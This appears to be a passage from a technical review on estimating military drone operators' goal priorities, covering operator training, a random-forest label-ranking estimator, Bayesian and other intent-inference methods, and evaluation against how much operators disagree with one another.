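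Both kinds of preparation made people more likely to give the dangerous job to the sturdier aircraft, especially in the first two rounds. The unprepared group gradually learned to do the same, and by the last two rounds the groups played similarly. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 points with the model card, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. On a three-question quiz about the agent's behavior, the prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the unprepared group 1.5, but the difference was not significant. Preparation therefore seems to have helped people reach a common strategy sooner, but not score much higher.

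The model card also shows a danger of teaching everyone the same lesson. Many of its readers gave all the dangerous work to the agent, which usually earned them about 1,300 points (600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged). But the agent couldn't identify every weapon by itself in time, so these players gave up the large bonus for finishing early. The model card's readers did well on average and had the highest scores in the final round, but few of them reached the very high scores of some riskier players. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration.

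People can also misjudge what a machine has learned from them. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Before each demonstration, people wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model matched their words to the concepts that the robot could learn. The researchers then calculated a mismatch score:

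mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

The score is 1 if the robot learns nothing. A group that received feedback based on this score taught 81 percent of the concepts, compared with 73 percent for a group told only whether the robot had learned anything and 68 percent for a group that received neither kind of feedback. The first group's advantage over the second was borderline. It passed a one-sided test but would have failed the more usual two-sided one.

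The people who received feedback on their intentions didn't feel that they understood the robot better. They rated the correctness of their own mental model at 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Trainers should therefore measure what operators do as well as ask them whether the training made sense.

As written, the score's formula penalizes lessons that the teacher didn't intend but doesn't count intended lessons that failed. In one of Richter and colleagues' examples, a teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors" but shows three colors and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colors. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, although they list the score as 0.5. An instructor who adapted the idea for drone operators would want to count both kinds of failure. After a flight, the operator could compare their own ranking with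 the one that an estimator inferred from their actions. Where the two differ, either the estimator is wrong or the operator didn't fly according to their stated priorities.

### A training procedure for priorities

These experiments and Schneider's proposals suggest a procedure that a squadron could try:

1. **Teach the vocabulary.** Operators explain each goal in their own words and describe an action that would serve it at another goal's expense. They then rank the goals twice in some simple, unchanged situations. Anyone whose two rankings differ widely needs more practice with the method before their disagreements with others mean much.
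2. **Find the cases that divide people.** Operators individually rank the goals in perhaps 20 recorded situations, including rare and ambiguous ones. The instructor chooses training cases from those with high divergence and sets aside others of the same kind for the final test.
3. **Rehearse variations.** Operators fly each case several times while the instructor changes one fact, such as the position of a storm or the range of an enemy missile. They should learn which facts ought to change the ranking, instead of memorizing one list for each scenario.
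4. **Compare rankings in the debriefing.** Everyone submits a ranking before discussion starts, so that the senior pilot's opinion doesn't become the group's. The discussion then begins with the goals whose ranks differ most.
5. **Measure agreement again.** Operators rank the goals in the cases that the instructor set aside, once soon after training and once some weeks later.

In a debriefing, one pilot might rank maneuverability first and arriving on time fifth, while another reverses the two and ranks everything else the same. If the first pilot thought a missile site was active and the second had heard that it wasn't, they don't disagree about priorities. If both thought it was active, the instructor can ask how late the aircraft could arrive before the convoy would be in more danger than the aircraft. The answer might be a rule that the whole squadron can use. Or either choice might be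 reasonable, in which case the squadron can adopt a convention or leave the decision to the pilot.

Divergence can easily fall even if the training has no effect. If an instructor selects the five cases with the highest divergence out of 20, some will have scored high partly by chance, so their average might drop from 0.5 to 0.43 the next time without any learning. Operators may also become more consistent just from ranking the goals repeatedly. Separating these effects from the effect of training requires a control group that ranks the same cases and flies the same number of hours but doesn't take part in the training.

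Researchers should also compare operators who trained in different groups. Twelve operators in three groups of four form 66 pairs, 18 within groups and 48 between them. If divergence falls to 0.15 within groups but stays at 0.4 between them, each group has developed its own convention. That might be good for crews who always fly together, but it would do little for an estimator that has to work for every operator in the role.

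### Agreement on the wrong priorities

Training that increases agreement can make everybody wrong in the same way. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies how to measure team knowledge, raised this concern in 2000. The larger meta-analysis doesn't clearly favor accuracy or similarity, because the correlations of 0.30 and 0.34 are too close to tell apart.

The problem could arise with scenarios like those in the drone study, which gave operators little reason to worry about staying in the air. If a squadron trained on them, its operators might learn to rank that goal near the bottom every time, and keep doing so on a long mission where fuel was scarce. They would still score very well on divergence. An estimator that learned from their rankings would also rank the goal too low, and the agents would then waste fuel.

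A squadron that deliberately changes its operators' priorities has a responsibility that a designer who only records them doesn't have, so it should compare the operators with a reference ranking as well as with one another. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reference, a theoretically ideal model and the model of a trained expert. The ideal is often hard to work out, so the squadron would probably have to use a ranking that several instructors produced independently and then discussed.

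Training toward a good reference also brings operators into agreement with one another. Divergence behaves like a distance, so two operators who are each within 0.1 of the reference can't be more than 0.2 apart. But operators can be very close to one another and all far from the reference. If the instructors themselves can't agree, there may be no correct answer. In that case a convention is enough, just as people passing in a hallway need to know which side to take but can use either.

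### Useful dissent

A crew that thinks alike may also fail to notice its mistakes. In the larger meta-analysis, team performance correlated more strongly with members knowing different things and knowing whom to ask (0.44) than with shared or accurate knowledge (0.32). The gap was much wider for how well members worked together (0.62 compared with 0.29). These comparisons are tentative because only four of the 65 studies examined both kinds of knowledge. Researchers also often measured the first kind by asking members to rate their own team, and people on a successful team may rate it generously.

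Still, the finding is a good reason not to make operators interchangeable. Operators can share priorities without having identical knowledge. The pilot may know that the engine is running hot while the sensor operator has seen children near the target. Once they have told each other, they may well rank the goals the same way. Training should therefore encourage operators to share what they have noticed, and aim for agreement among people who have the same facts.

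Some operators will still disagree after everybody has the same facts, and occasionally they will be right. An operator who consistently gives avoiding damage to the aircraft a higher priority than everyone else does may have survived a failure that the others have only read about. The instructor should record the minority ranking and its reasons, even if the squadron adopts a different convention, and reconsider it if later missions support it. Arguments about priorities also do much less harm in a debriefing than during an attack, so a squadron can encourage them on the ground and still expect crews to follow an agreed default when they have no time to talk.

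### Shared knowledge or good interaction

Cooke and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to adding up what each person knows. In their theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking consists mainly of what its members do together, such as asking, warning and correcting one another, so this method would miss much of it. Cooke recommends questioning the team as a group, so that members have to agree on an answer and their usual leadership and communication habits affect it.

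Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) trained teams to operate a simulated drone in one of three ways. Some teams practiced set procedures, some cross-trained, and the rest practiced while the experimenters disrupted their usual ways of communicating, which forced them to find new ways to coordinate. The teams then faced three missions that tested how well they adapted to new situations. Those trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the missions. Cross-training increased shared knowledge of teamwork, but it produced the highest average score only in the third. Increasing shared knowledge was therefore not the most reliable way to prepare teams for surprises.

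This is a strong objection to making shared knowledge the only goal of team training. It is a weaker objection to estimating one operator's priorities, since an individual can have priorities even if the crew's performance depends on how its members interact. But a crew may settle its priorities in conversation, and then neither member's private ranking would describe what the crew is trying to do. The drone study couldn't detect this, because each participant controlled the aircraft alone.

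Researchers could test whose priorities the agents need to estimate by having a pilot and a sensor operator rank the goals separately, talk for a minute, and rank them together. If the joint ranking usually matches the pilot's, an estimate of the pilot's priorities would be enough. If it usually falls between the two, the agents may need to estimate both. If the conversation regularly produces an order neither started with, the estimator would need information about the conversation. Schneider suggests that studies of larger crews could track communication while asking each member for a ranking. Trainers could also easily add disruptions like those in Gorman's experiment to the rehearsal stage of the training procedure.

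### Whether training would make an estimator more accurate

Greater agreement among operators would at least make better accuracy possible. Suppose an estimator gives every operator in a situation the same ranking. Because divergence behaves like a distance, the estimator's average error can't be less than half the average divergence between pairs of operators. If the average divergence is 0.45, the average error is at least 0.225. If training reduces the divergence to 0.25, the minimum error falls to 0.125. The estimator might not get close to that minimum, though, because it still has to recognize the situation from the data.

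Schneider did not test whether training operators improves the estimator. Neither did Bowers and colleagues, who measured strategies and scores, or Richter and colleagues, who measured how much people taught a robot. Nikolaidis and Shah came closer, since their robot had to learn what each person wanted, but they compared two ways of teaching the robot and did not train people toward a common standard.

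A direct test would need two groups of operators, one with the training and one without. For each group, researchers would build an estimator from some members, then test it on other members in situations it hadn't encountered. They should also test a fixed list of priorities, because training might merely teach everyone to put the same three goals first at all times. In that case, the estimator's error would fall, but so would the fixed list's, and the estimator would be no more useful than before. Training helps the estimator most if operators learn to change their priorities in the same way when the situation changes.

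Training can also make an existing estimator less accurate. In an example from Wray and colleagues, new tactics tell air defense operators to ignore aircraft that aren't heading toward friendly forces, but the agent still follows the old doctrine and sends an aircraft to identify every potential threat. An estimator that learned from rankings collected before a change in training would also assume outdated priorities. After any course that changes operators' priorities, designers would need to collect new rankings before relying on the existing estimator.

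## Building the estimator

Once designers have a list of goals and a set of rankings from trained operators, they can build the estimator. It predicts how an operator would rank the goals when nobody has paused the mission to ask. Schneider treats this as a label-ranking problem. A label-ranking program puts a fixed set of labels in order, here the nine quality goals, rather than picking one label for each case as a spam filter does. Nine goals can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and the program had only 131 rankings to learn from, so it had to be able to produce rankings that no operator had given.

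### Turning a flight into numbers

The simulator logged event notices, each a time-stamped record of something that had happened or changed. When the aircraft moved, for example, the notice included its ground speed, altitude, heading, navigation mode, attitude and bank angle. The software logged some data every two seconds and other data whenever an event occurred. The 21 flights produced more than 115,000 notices.

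A program that learned directly from this log could pick up patterns that hold only in one scenario, such as a link between a call sign and a particular ranking. Schneider therefore replaced names with roles, such as "customer", and converted each position to a distance and direction from the aircraft or from the spot its sensor was pointed at.

Airspace restrictions, other aircraft and objects on the ground needed separate treatment because their number varied. Schneider divided the areas around the aircraft and around the sensor's spot into four zones each, then gave every zone a score for each of the three types, based on how many items of that type it contained and how close they were, for a total of 24 scores.

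A situation vector combined these scores with data on the aircraft, sensor, route, weather and use of the interface. It listed 113 features describing one moment of the flight, and the software updated it every four seconds from the latest notice of each type. Schneider later found that the vector left out the status of the data link, so it could not distinguish situations that differed only in link status. Losing that link was one of the disturbances in the third mission.

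### Attaching the rankings

Operators gave five to seven rankings per mission, but the program needed one for every vector. Schneider divided each flight into periods of stability and disturbance, and gave every vector in a period the ranking that best matched that period. In the first mission, operators ranked their goals while watching the compound, dealt with the new airspace restriction, and then went back to watching the compound. Schneider used the same ranking for both periods of watching.

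This method assumes that priorities hold steady between disturbances. It also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Schneider trained the program on 16 flights and kept five for testing. The training flights supplied nearly 7,000 vectors but only about 100 separate rankings. A situation that lasted ten minutes contributed 150 copies of its ranking, while a one-minute emergency contributed 15, so long quiet stretches counted more than short critical ones. Designers could correct this by giving each ranking the same total weight.

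Neighboring vectors are also nearly identical. When tuning the program, Schneider first divided the vectors into groups, trained the program on some and checked it on the rest. It scored unrealistically well because a vector in one group often had a near copy in another. Schneider then repeated the check with two whole flights held out.

### Growing the trees

*Random Forest for Label Ranking* (Zhou and Qiu, 2016) describes the method that Schneider adapted. A decision tree sorts cases through yes-or-no tests, such as whether the aircraft is above a certain altitude. Each test divides the training vectors into two groups, which later tests divide again, and the final groups are the tree's leaves. To make a prediction, the program puts a new vector through the same tests and looks up the rankings in the leaf it reaches.

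A random forest combines many such trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Under Zhou and Qiu's rule, a tree would consider seven of 113 features at each split.

Schneider added two kinds of test to the trees. One checks whether a category matches, such as whether the operator is number 57. The other checks whether a feature has a value, since the features that describe a holding pattern are blank while the operator is flying the aircraft directly.

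At each split, the program chooses the test that best separates the vectors by their top-ranked goal. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of vectors with a given goal on top, and the sum covers every goal that appears on top. Suppose a group has eight vectors, four with custody of the target on top and four with maneuverability. Its entropy is 1. One test puts three maneuverability vectors and one custody vector on one side, and the remaining four on the other. Both sides have an entropy of 0.81, so the test gains 0.19. A test that separated the two goals perfectly would gain 1.

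Zhou and Qiu call this a compromise. Treating every distinct ranking as its own category would be simpler, but could produce far too many categories. More complicated measures account for how similar the rankings are. Looking only at the top goal can be badly misleading when the whole order matters. The tree treats two rankings as identical if they share a top goal, even when the other eight goals are in reverse order (a divergence of 0.8), but as different if only their top two goals are swapped (a divergence of 0.05). A measure of similarity would probably suit drone operators better, especially if the same one or two goals usually come first.

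### Merging rankings with a Borda count

A leaf usually contains several rankings, which the program merges with a Borda count, a voting method that orders the goals by their average rank. Suppose that three operators rank four goals:

| Goal | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Average | Merged rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Maneuverability | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2 |
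| Time on Target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Time on Station | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |

The operators' rankings diverge from one another by 0.5. The merged ranking, which none of them gave, diverges from each by 0.25, so its average error is the smallest any single ranking could achieve here. The program merges rankings twice, first within each leaf and then across all the trees.

One extreme vote can shift an average a lot. Suppose that four of five operators rank maneuverability first and custody second, while the fifth ranks custody first and maneuverability ninth. The average rank is 2.6 for maneuverability and 1.8 for custody, so custody places first even though four of the five operators put maneuverability first.

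This fits poorly with how Schneider measures error. Zhou and Qiu explain that a Borda count gives the best result if we square the differences between ranks. Schneider's measure, divergence, adds up the differences without squaring them, so ordering the goals by their median rank would match it better.

Zhou and Qiu chose the Borda count mainly because it is fast. Finding the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs can be impractically slow with many labels. *Heuristic Search for Rank Aggregation with Application to Label Ranking* (2022) describes the Borda count as a weak heuristic and proposes a more powerful search. With nine goals, neither method is necessary, because a computer can check all 362,880 rankings.

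### Seven layers or nine

Schneider also had to choose the number of trees, the number of layers in each, and the length of time each vector covered. The text of the dissertation gives the final choice as 25 trees, nine layers and four seconds, but the table of settings lists seven layers for 25 trees and four seconds.

Seven layers seems more likely to be right. Schneider writes that going from seven layers to nine barely reduced the error and let the trees memorize the data. The evidence was that about 70 percent of leaves reached the full depth with seven layers, but only 25 percent did with nine. In the best-performing version, 66 percent did, close to the result for seven.

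Both depths are large for so little data. A tree with seven layers can have up to 128 leaves, which is more than the number of separate rankings in the training flights, and one with nine layers can have up to 512.

### Five versions of the program

Schneider trained five versions of the estimator, which differed in whether their inputs included the elapsed time, the operator's top goal and the operator's identity. All five used the other features.

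| Version | Elapsed time | Stated top goal | Operator's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | No |

Two features, the fuel remaining and the time until it would fall to a set level, tracked the elapsed time because every flight started with full tanks and burned fuel at a nearly constant rate. In a scripted mission, the elapsed time partly indicates which events have already happened. On a real flight, a storm or a firefight could come at any time, so a program that had learned to rely on elapsed time would probably do worse than it did in the simulator.

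The stated top goal represents an operator who selects one goal and leaves the program to rank the other eight. Schneider copied it from the ranking that the program was trying to predict, which works badly with the way the trees grow. Testing whether the stated goal is custody separates out every ranking in a group that has custody on top. The program stops dividing a group once it contains only one top goal, so all these rankings are merged in one leaf, whatever the situation. Choosing features at random limits the problem, because this test isn't available at many splits. But it would be better to fix the stated goal at the top of the ranking and grow the trees to predict the order of the others.

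Version 4, which had all this information, did best in Schneider's tests. Its trees split most often on the stated goal, followed by the operator's identity, the distance to the nearest airspace restriction and the two fuel features. They seldom used features about radio and chat messages, which Schneider attributes to the method's poor handling of sparse data (features that are usually empty). This is a considerable weakness, because a single radio call can change what a crew should care about. Each version took about 20 minutes to train on an ordinary four-core processor and could process a whole flight in a few seconds.

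### Agreement as a starting point

A Bayesian program keeps a probability for each goal the operator might have and updates it after each observation. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by how likely the observation would be if the operator had that goal. The program also needs starting probabilities, called the prior, which shared training helps to set.

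Suppose nine in ten operators put maneuverability first in a certain situation and the tenth puts custody first. The odds in favor of maneuverability are 9 to 1. The operator then speeds up, which is twice as likely if maneuverability comes first as if custody does. The odds double to 18 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.90 to 18/19, or about 0.95. If operators were evenly split, the same action would raise the odds from even to 2 to 1, and the probability would rise from 0.50 to only about 0.67.

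The table continues the calculation for further observations of the same strength. The last column shows what happens if the observations favor custody instead.

| Observations | Nine in ten agree, evidence for maneuverability | Even split, evidence for maneuverability | Nine in ten agree, evidence for custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
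| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

When operators are evenly split, four observations don't quite match what one observation achieves when operators agree. But a strong prior makes the program slower to recognize an exception. If the operator is the one in ten who puts custody first, the program needs four observations before it favors custody. The observations also have to be independent. Several readings from the same turn are closer to one observation than to several.

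Training can also make each observation more informative. Schneider notes that agents can make confident assumptions about trained operators' mental models and procedures. For example, if every operator who cares most about maneuverability responds to a threat by speeding up, then speeding up is stronger evidence of that priority than if some of them turn away or climb instead.

The prior has to come from similar situations, and it should give some probability even to goals that nobody in the sample put first. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so otherwise the program could not recognize an operator who had one of those goals.

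Many Bayesian programs make no use of agreement. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2021) and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) both start with every goal equally likely. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) covers problems in which the person and the robot both know the prior. In principle, the person can then work out the robot's current belief and choose an action that will inform it. Drone operators could do this only if their training covered how the estimator responds to their actions.

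Panagopoulos and colleagues had four experienced operators drive a simulated robot to points of interest. The program compared the points by their direction and distance along a drivable path. At each step, it assumed an 80 percent chance that the operator's goal hadn't changed, so older evidence gradually counted for less. In some runs, operators could also click on their goal, which raised its probability to 95 percent. This effect faded over ten seconds. In the two layouts where the researchers tested clicking, it increased the share of correct predictions from 68 to 91 percent and from 65 to 96 percent.

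Most of the errors without the click came from goals that lay in roughly the same direction. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes the general problem that an action reveals little about a person's goal when people with different goals would do the same thing. An action reveals much more at a "critical decision point", where they would act differently. An operator who wants to save fuel and one who wants to stay quiet may both fly slowly until a threat appears. *I See What You Want* (2026) separates the current action from the mission it serves and predicts both, because the same action can serve different goals.

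Bayesian inference fits best when there are few possibilities and designers can specify how each would affect the operator's behavior. The evidence can be varied. For example, *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines an operator's gaze with the robot's motion. Nine goals have too many full rankings for designers to specify how an operator would act under each. Designers could instead track only the top goal, which leaves nine possibilities, or a few rankings that operators commonly give.

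### Learning a reward from choices

Operators don't always choose the action that best serves their goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a program that allows for this by assuming that people are "noisily rational", so better actions are more likely but not certain. A common version of the assumption is:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−*β* × cost of the action)

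A larger *β* means the person more reliably chooses the lower-cost action. If one of two options costs one unit more than the other, the person picks the lower-cost one about 73 percent of the time when *β* is 1, and 95 percent when it is 3. The researchers calibrated their program on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals.

In that program, the designer decides what counts as a cost. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists inverse reinforcement learning among the established ways to infer intent. This method infers what people value from their choices. Suppose a pilot regularly burns an extra 40 kilograms of fuel to save six minutes but won't do so to save two. For this pilot, 40 kilograms of fuel is worth between two and six minutes. An autopilot could directly use this strength of preference, which a ranking leaves out.

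The method suits route planning, where operators often choose between options whose consequences a computer can calculate. The maps of valued places that Ray and colleagues built are a related approach. The method is less suitable when the log omits what limited a choice. A pilot may have taken the faster route because air traffic control had closed the slower one, in which case the program can't infer anything about fuel from the choice. Several sets of values can also explain the same choices, so the program needs examples in which the goals conflict.

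### Finding patterns in the operator's actions

A hidden Markov model can learn from a log of actions even if the operator's goals aren't recorded. It treats the actions as products of hidden states, and learns how likely each state is to produce each action and how likely one state is to follow another. In *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings*, Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011) applied this method to data from 49 people who each spent ten minutes directing a team of simulated aircraft and underwater vehicles. The researchers trained some models on labels they had written, such as "monitoring" and "visual task", and trained another to group the actions without labels.

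The model without labels fit the recorded actions better. It also set apart the high-altitude aircraft and underwater vehicles, which operators used less often. The labeled models had no separate state for the high-altitude aircraft, although operators needed that aircraft to identify some targets. Boussemart and colleagues conclude that supervised learning, which trains on labeled examples, is probably the wrong approach to modeling operators' mental states, because nobody can observe those states to label them correctly.

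That conclusion doesn't apply directly to the drone study. Boussemart and colleagues had no experts to label the data, because the system was futuristic, and their labels covered only about 80 percent of the training sequences. Schneider's labels came from the operators, who can report that they care more about fuel than speed even if they can't describe everything in their minds. The criticism applies better to the stretches between pauses, where Schneider had to assume that the last suitable ranking still held.

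The hidden states also represent activities such as navigating or checking on a vehicle. They don't indicate whether the operator would rather save fuel or stay maneuverable, so researchers would still have to ask the operator. A hidden Markov model is most useful when there are plenty of actions and few rankings. It could detect when an operator switches to a new kind of work, which the estimator could use as another feature. Boussemart and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to jobs such as air traffic control, where people can monitor for long periods without touching the interface.

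Standard hidden Markov models also handle time crudely, because the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, however long the operator has been in it. If that chance is 10 percent, the average stay is ten steps, but the most likely stay is one step. A variant called a hidden semi-Markov model represents durations explicitly and would suit missions with phases of fairly predictable length.

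### Estimating what the operator knows

Schneider's vector describes the situation as the simulator recorded it, but operators rank their goals according to the situation as they understand it. Two pilots can therefore have identical vectors but different rankings if one missed a radio call. To predict both rankings correctly, a program would need to estimate what each pilot knows.

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) studied this with a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The program kept one record of what the robot had seen and another of the part of this that the person could also have seen. Every 30 seconds, the game paused and the person answered two questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups they could make. The program then predicted their answers, using either handwritten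 rules or the language model GPT-4.

Both methods predicted the 30 participants' answers only moderately well, scoring roughly 50 to 75 percent. Narrowing the robot's view of the kitchen made no significant difference. Kolb and Feigh suggest that people had usually seen the relevant changes but didn't always remember them. If so, a better model of attention and memory would improve the predictions more than better cameras would.

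*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a simulated house where somebody had moved most of the objects. The robot followed a simulated person through the rooms and estimated where that person now believed each object was. Its estimates were off by about 0.36 meters per object on average, and more than a third of this error came from the simulator. The simulated person noticed and remembered everything in view. The cooking game suggests that real people don't, so the error would probably be larger with them.

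An estimate of the operator's beliefs can start from the drone software's records of which messages it displayed and where the camera was pointing, but these don't show which messages the operator read. Estimating beliefs is worth the effort when operators disagree mainly because they have different facts, and it works best alongside another method. The program would first estimate how the operator understands the situation, then use that estimate to predict the ranking.

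### Taking intent from written instructions

When operators have already said what they want, a language model can use their words. In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026), operators typed requests to a pair of robot arms that take apart electric car batteries. The system ran the same model six times to get candidate plans, then used the model again to select one that met a set of rules. A simple program then removed from the plan any object that wasn't in the scene. On 600 requests, 82.4 percent of the system's plans were completely correct, compared with 76.1 percent for a single run of the model.

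The requests could be incomplete. In Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025), *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, an operator could ask for one battery cell, and the model would add the screws and cables that the robots had to remove first. The extra checking raised the average time from 5.6 seconds to 32.7, which is fine for taking apart a battery but slow for a drone crew under fire. Almost all of the extra time went on running the model repeatedly, and the final program took about 0.2 seconds.

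These operators stated what they wanted done, so the results are only indirect evidence about priorities. But drone crews also state priorities in ordinary speech. "We have to be there by ten, however much fuel it takes" puts one goal above another, and a language model could extract that order from a radio call or a chat message. The estimator might then be able to use the messages that were largely unused in Schneider's trees. A simple check could ensure that the output lists each of the nine goals exactly once. Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a current one could do, but even a better model can't extract a priority that nobody has mentioned.

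### One model for the role or one for each person

Designers also have to decide whose data each model should learn from. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition* (2023) mentions earlier work on robotic wheelchairs that used a separate model for each user. This makes sense for a wheelchair, which one person may use every day for years. A drone can have a different pilot every shift, and there is no data from a new pilot to train a model on.

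Data are scarce even for existing operators. The drone study has about 19 rankings per person, or roughly six for each mission. A forest trained on one pilot's 19 rankings would have very little data to generalize from. A model for the role can use all 131 rankings, but it will repeatedly make the same errors for a pilot who consistently differs from the others.

A compromise is to start with the estimate for the role and adjust it as evidence about the person accumulates:

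adjusted rank = (*n* × person's average rank + *k* × role's average rank) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has ranked the goal in similar situations, and *k* determines how much evidence it takes to move the adjusted rank away from the role's average. Suppose that operators rank maneuverability third on average and one pilot has ranked it sixth on two occasions. If *k* is 4, the adjusted rank is (2 × 6 + 4 × 3)/6 = 4. After 12 such occasions, it is 5.25. The program calculates an adjusted rank for every goal and then sorts the goals by it.

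The best value of *k* is the variance of one person's rankings across similar occasions, divided by the variance between people. If pilots are individually consistent but differ from one another, *k* is small and the program should adapt quickly. If each pilot's rankings vary a lot across similar occasions, *k* is large and the program should adapt slowly, because two unusual rankings may mean very little. *k* can't be calculated from the drone study, because it lacks repeated rankings.

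Version 4 adjusts for the person more crudely, by letting trees test the operator's identity. Each test separates one pilot's vectors from everyone else's, leaving less data on at least one side. A new pilot matches none of the identity tests and gets an estimate based on the remaining operators. This is a reasonable fallback, but the program can't gradually adapt to the new pilot without retraining.

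When operators form two distinct groups, the program should keep a separate ranking for each, because an average would describe neither. It should then use Bayes' rule to work out which group the current operator belongs to.

For drone crews, it seems best to start with a model for the role and adjust it for people who have consistently differed from it. Fully personal models are worth building only if the same people will use the system for a long time and disagree in ways that training doesn't resolve.

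### Rare situations with little data

A random forest returns a ranking for any vector, even one unlike its training data. Suppose the generator fails during a strike, but the training data include a generator failure only during a search. The new vector still reaches a leaf in every tree, and the program merges the rankings stored there. Designers can detect some of these cases by recording how many separate rankings and different operators each leaf contains, and how much the trees' answers differ. The number of vectors in a leaf is misleading, because one operator produces 90 of them in a single six-minute emergency.

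If an event happens once in 200 flights, collecting 30 examples from ordinary flights takes about 6,000 flights, which is impractical. Researchers can instead stage the event in a simulator, or show many operators a recording and ask them to rank the goals. Recordings are much cheaper, but operators watching them aren't under time pressure and don't take part in the events, so researchers should check some of the answers against simulated flights.

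Designers can also borrow data from related situations. If they have only two rankings for a generator failure but 40 for equipment failures in general, they can use the formula for adjusting to a person, replacing the role's average with the average for equipment failures. This helps only if the events affect priorities similarly. A generator failure and a lost data link are both equipment failures, but they may affect priorities differently because only the lost link prevents the operator from commanding the aircraft.

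Written rules are another option for emergencies with an established procedure. Schneider notes that older, rule-based cockpit assistants could change their assessment of a situation quickly. A designer could add a rule that ranks protecting the aircraft near the top after a generator failure, and replace the rule once there are enough rankings to learn from.

For events with neither data nor a procedure, several instructors could independently rank the goals, and the designer could use their rankings as the prior. If nine out of ten put the same goal first, the program would have a useful starting point before anyone had flown the situation. If they split evenly, the prior should be even too, and the program would have to rely on what the operator does or says.

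## Testing the estimator against operators' own disagreement

Nobody can measure an operator's priorities directly, so designers can check an estimate of those priorities only against the operator's own account.

The operator's next action is a poor substitute for the operator's own disagreement. In *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, Hung, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a problem they call "intention by outcome", in which a system treats intentions as valid only if people carry them out. Their case study concerns people who intend to speak but don't. Similarly, a drone pilot could prioritize maneuverability because of a possible missile site, then fly straight and level for ten minutes because no missile appears. A program that learned only from outcomes would infer that the pilot didn't care about maneuverability.

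Schneider therefore compared the program's estimates with the rankings that operators gave when the mission paused. Because it isn't obvious how large an error is acceptable, Schneider judged the errors against how much the operators disagreed with one another. If trained colleagues in the same situation differ by 0.4, an estimator can hardly be expected to match every operator exactly.

### Results on five flights

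Schneider chose the five test flights at random from the 21, but they had to include each of the three missions and at least three operators.

The first test used the two moments closest to each ranking, which gave 56 test points. For all five versions of the program, the median divergence between the estimate and the operator's ranking was 0.40 to 0.45. That is well below the average of 0.67 for random rankings, but it is about the level Schneider regards as a significant difference of perspective.

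For some versions, the errors clustered around two values, 0.4 and 0.7, and an error of 0.7 is no better than guessing. The high errors came mainly from operator 57's second mission and operator 53's third. In each of those missions, that operator had differed from the group more than anyone else. Only three of the 21 flights were outliers of this kind, and a random draw of five would include at least two of them about one time in eight. The draw was somewhat unlucky, and most others would probably have produced lower errors, but a working estimator would have to serve these two men as well.

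The second test used all 2,353 estimates from the five flights, one every four seconds over about 2.6 hours. The median divergence was 0.5, or 0.4 without operator 57's flight.

Schneider then compared these errors with the operator-agreement baseline, which for each situation is the range containing the middle half of the divergences between pairs of operators. If the program's estimates were only as accurate as another operator's ranking, about a quarter of its errors would fall above this range and a quarter below it.

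| | Worse than the range | Within it | Better than the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from another operator's ranking | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Best version of the program | 16.4% | 42.8% | 40.8% |
| All five versions | 16.4–21.9% | 42.4–54.8% | 28.9–40.8% |

All five versions beat the expected figures at both ends, and Schneider concludes that the program can estimate intent more accurately than the baseline.

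### Which inputs helped

The five versions did not differ significantly on the first test. Schneider ranked them on the second test, using a score that combined two ratios. One ratio compares the estimates that were worse than the range with all the rest, and the other compares the estimates within the range with those that were better.

| Inputs added to the basic features | Score (lower is better) |
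|---|---|
| None | 0.574 |
| Stated top goal | 0.552 |
| Elapsed time | 0.530 |
| Elapsed time and stated top goal | 0.526 |
| Elapsed time, stated top goal and operator's identity | 0.418 |

The operator's identity made by far the largest difference. The stated top goal helped only slightly, which is surprising because it reveals part of the answer. Someone who knew the top goal and guessed the order of the other eight would have an average divergence of 0.525, compared with 0.667 for guessing all nine. The program probably made poor use of this input, since nothing forced it to put the stated goal first.

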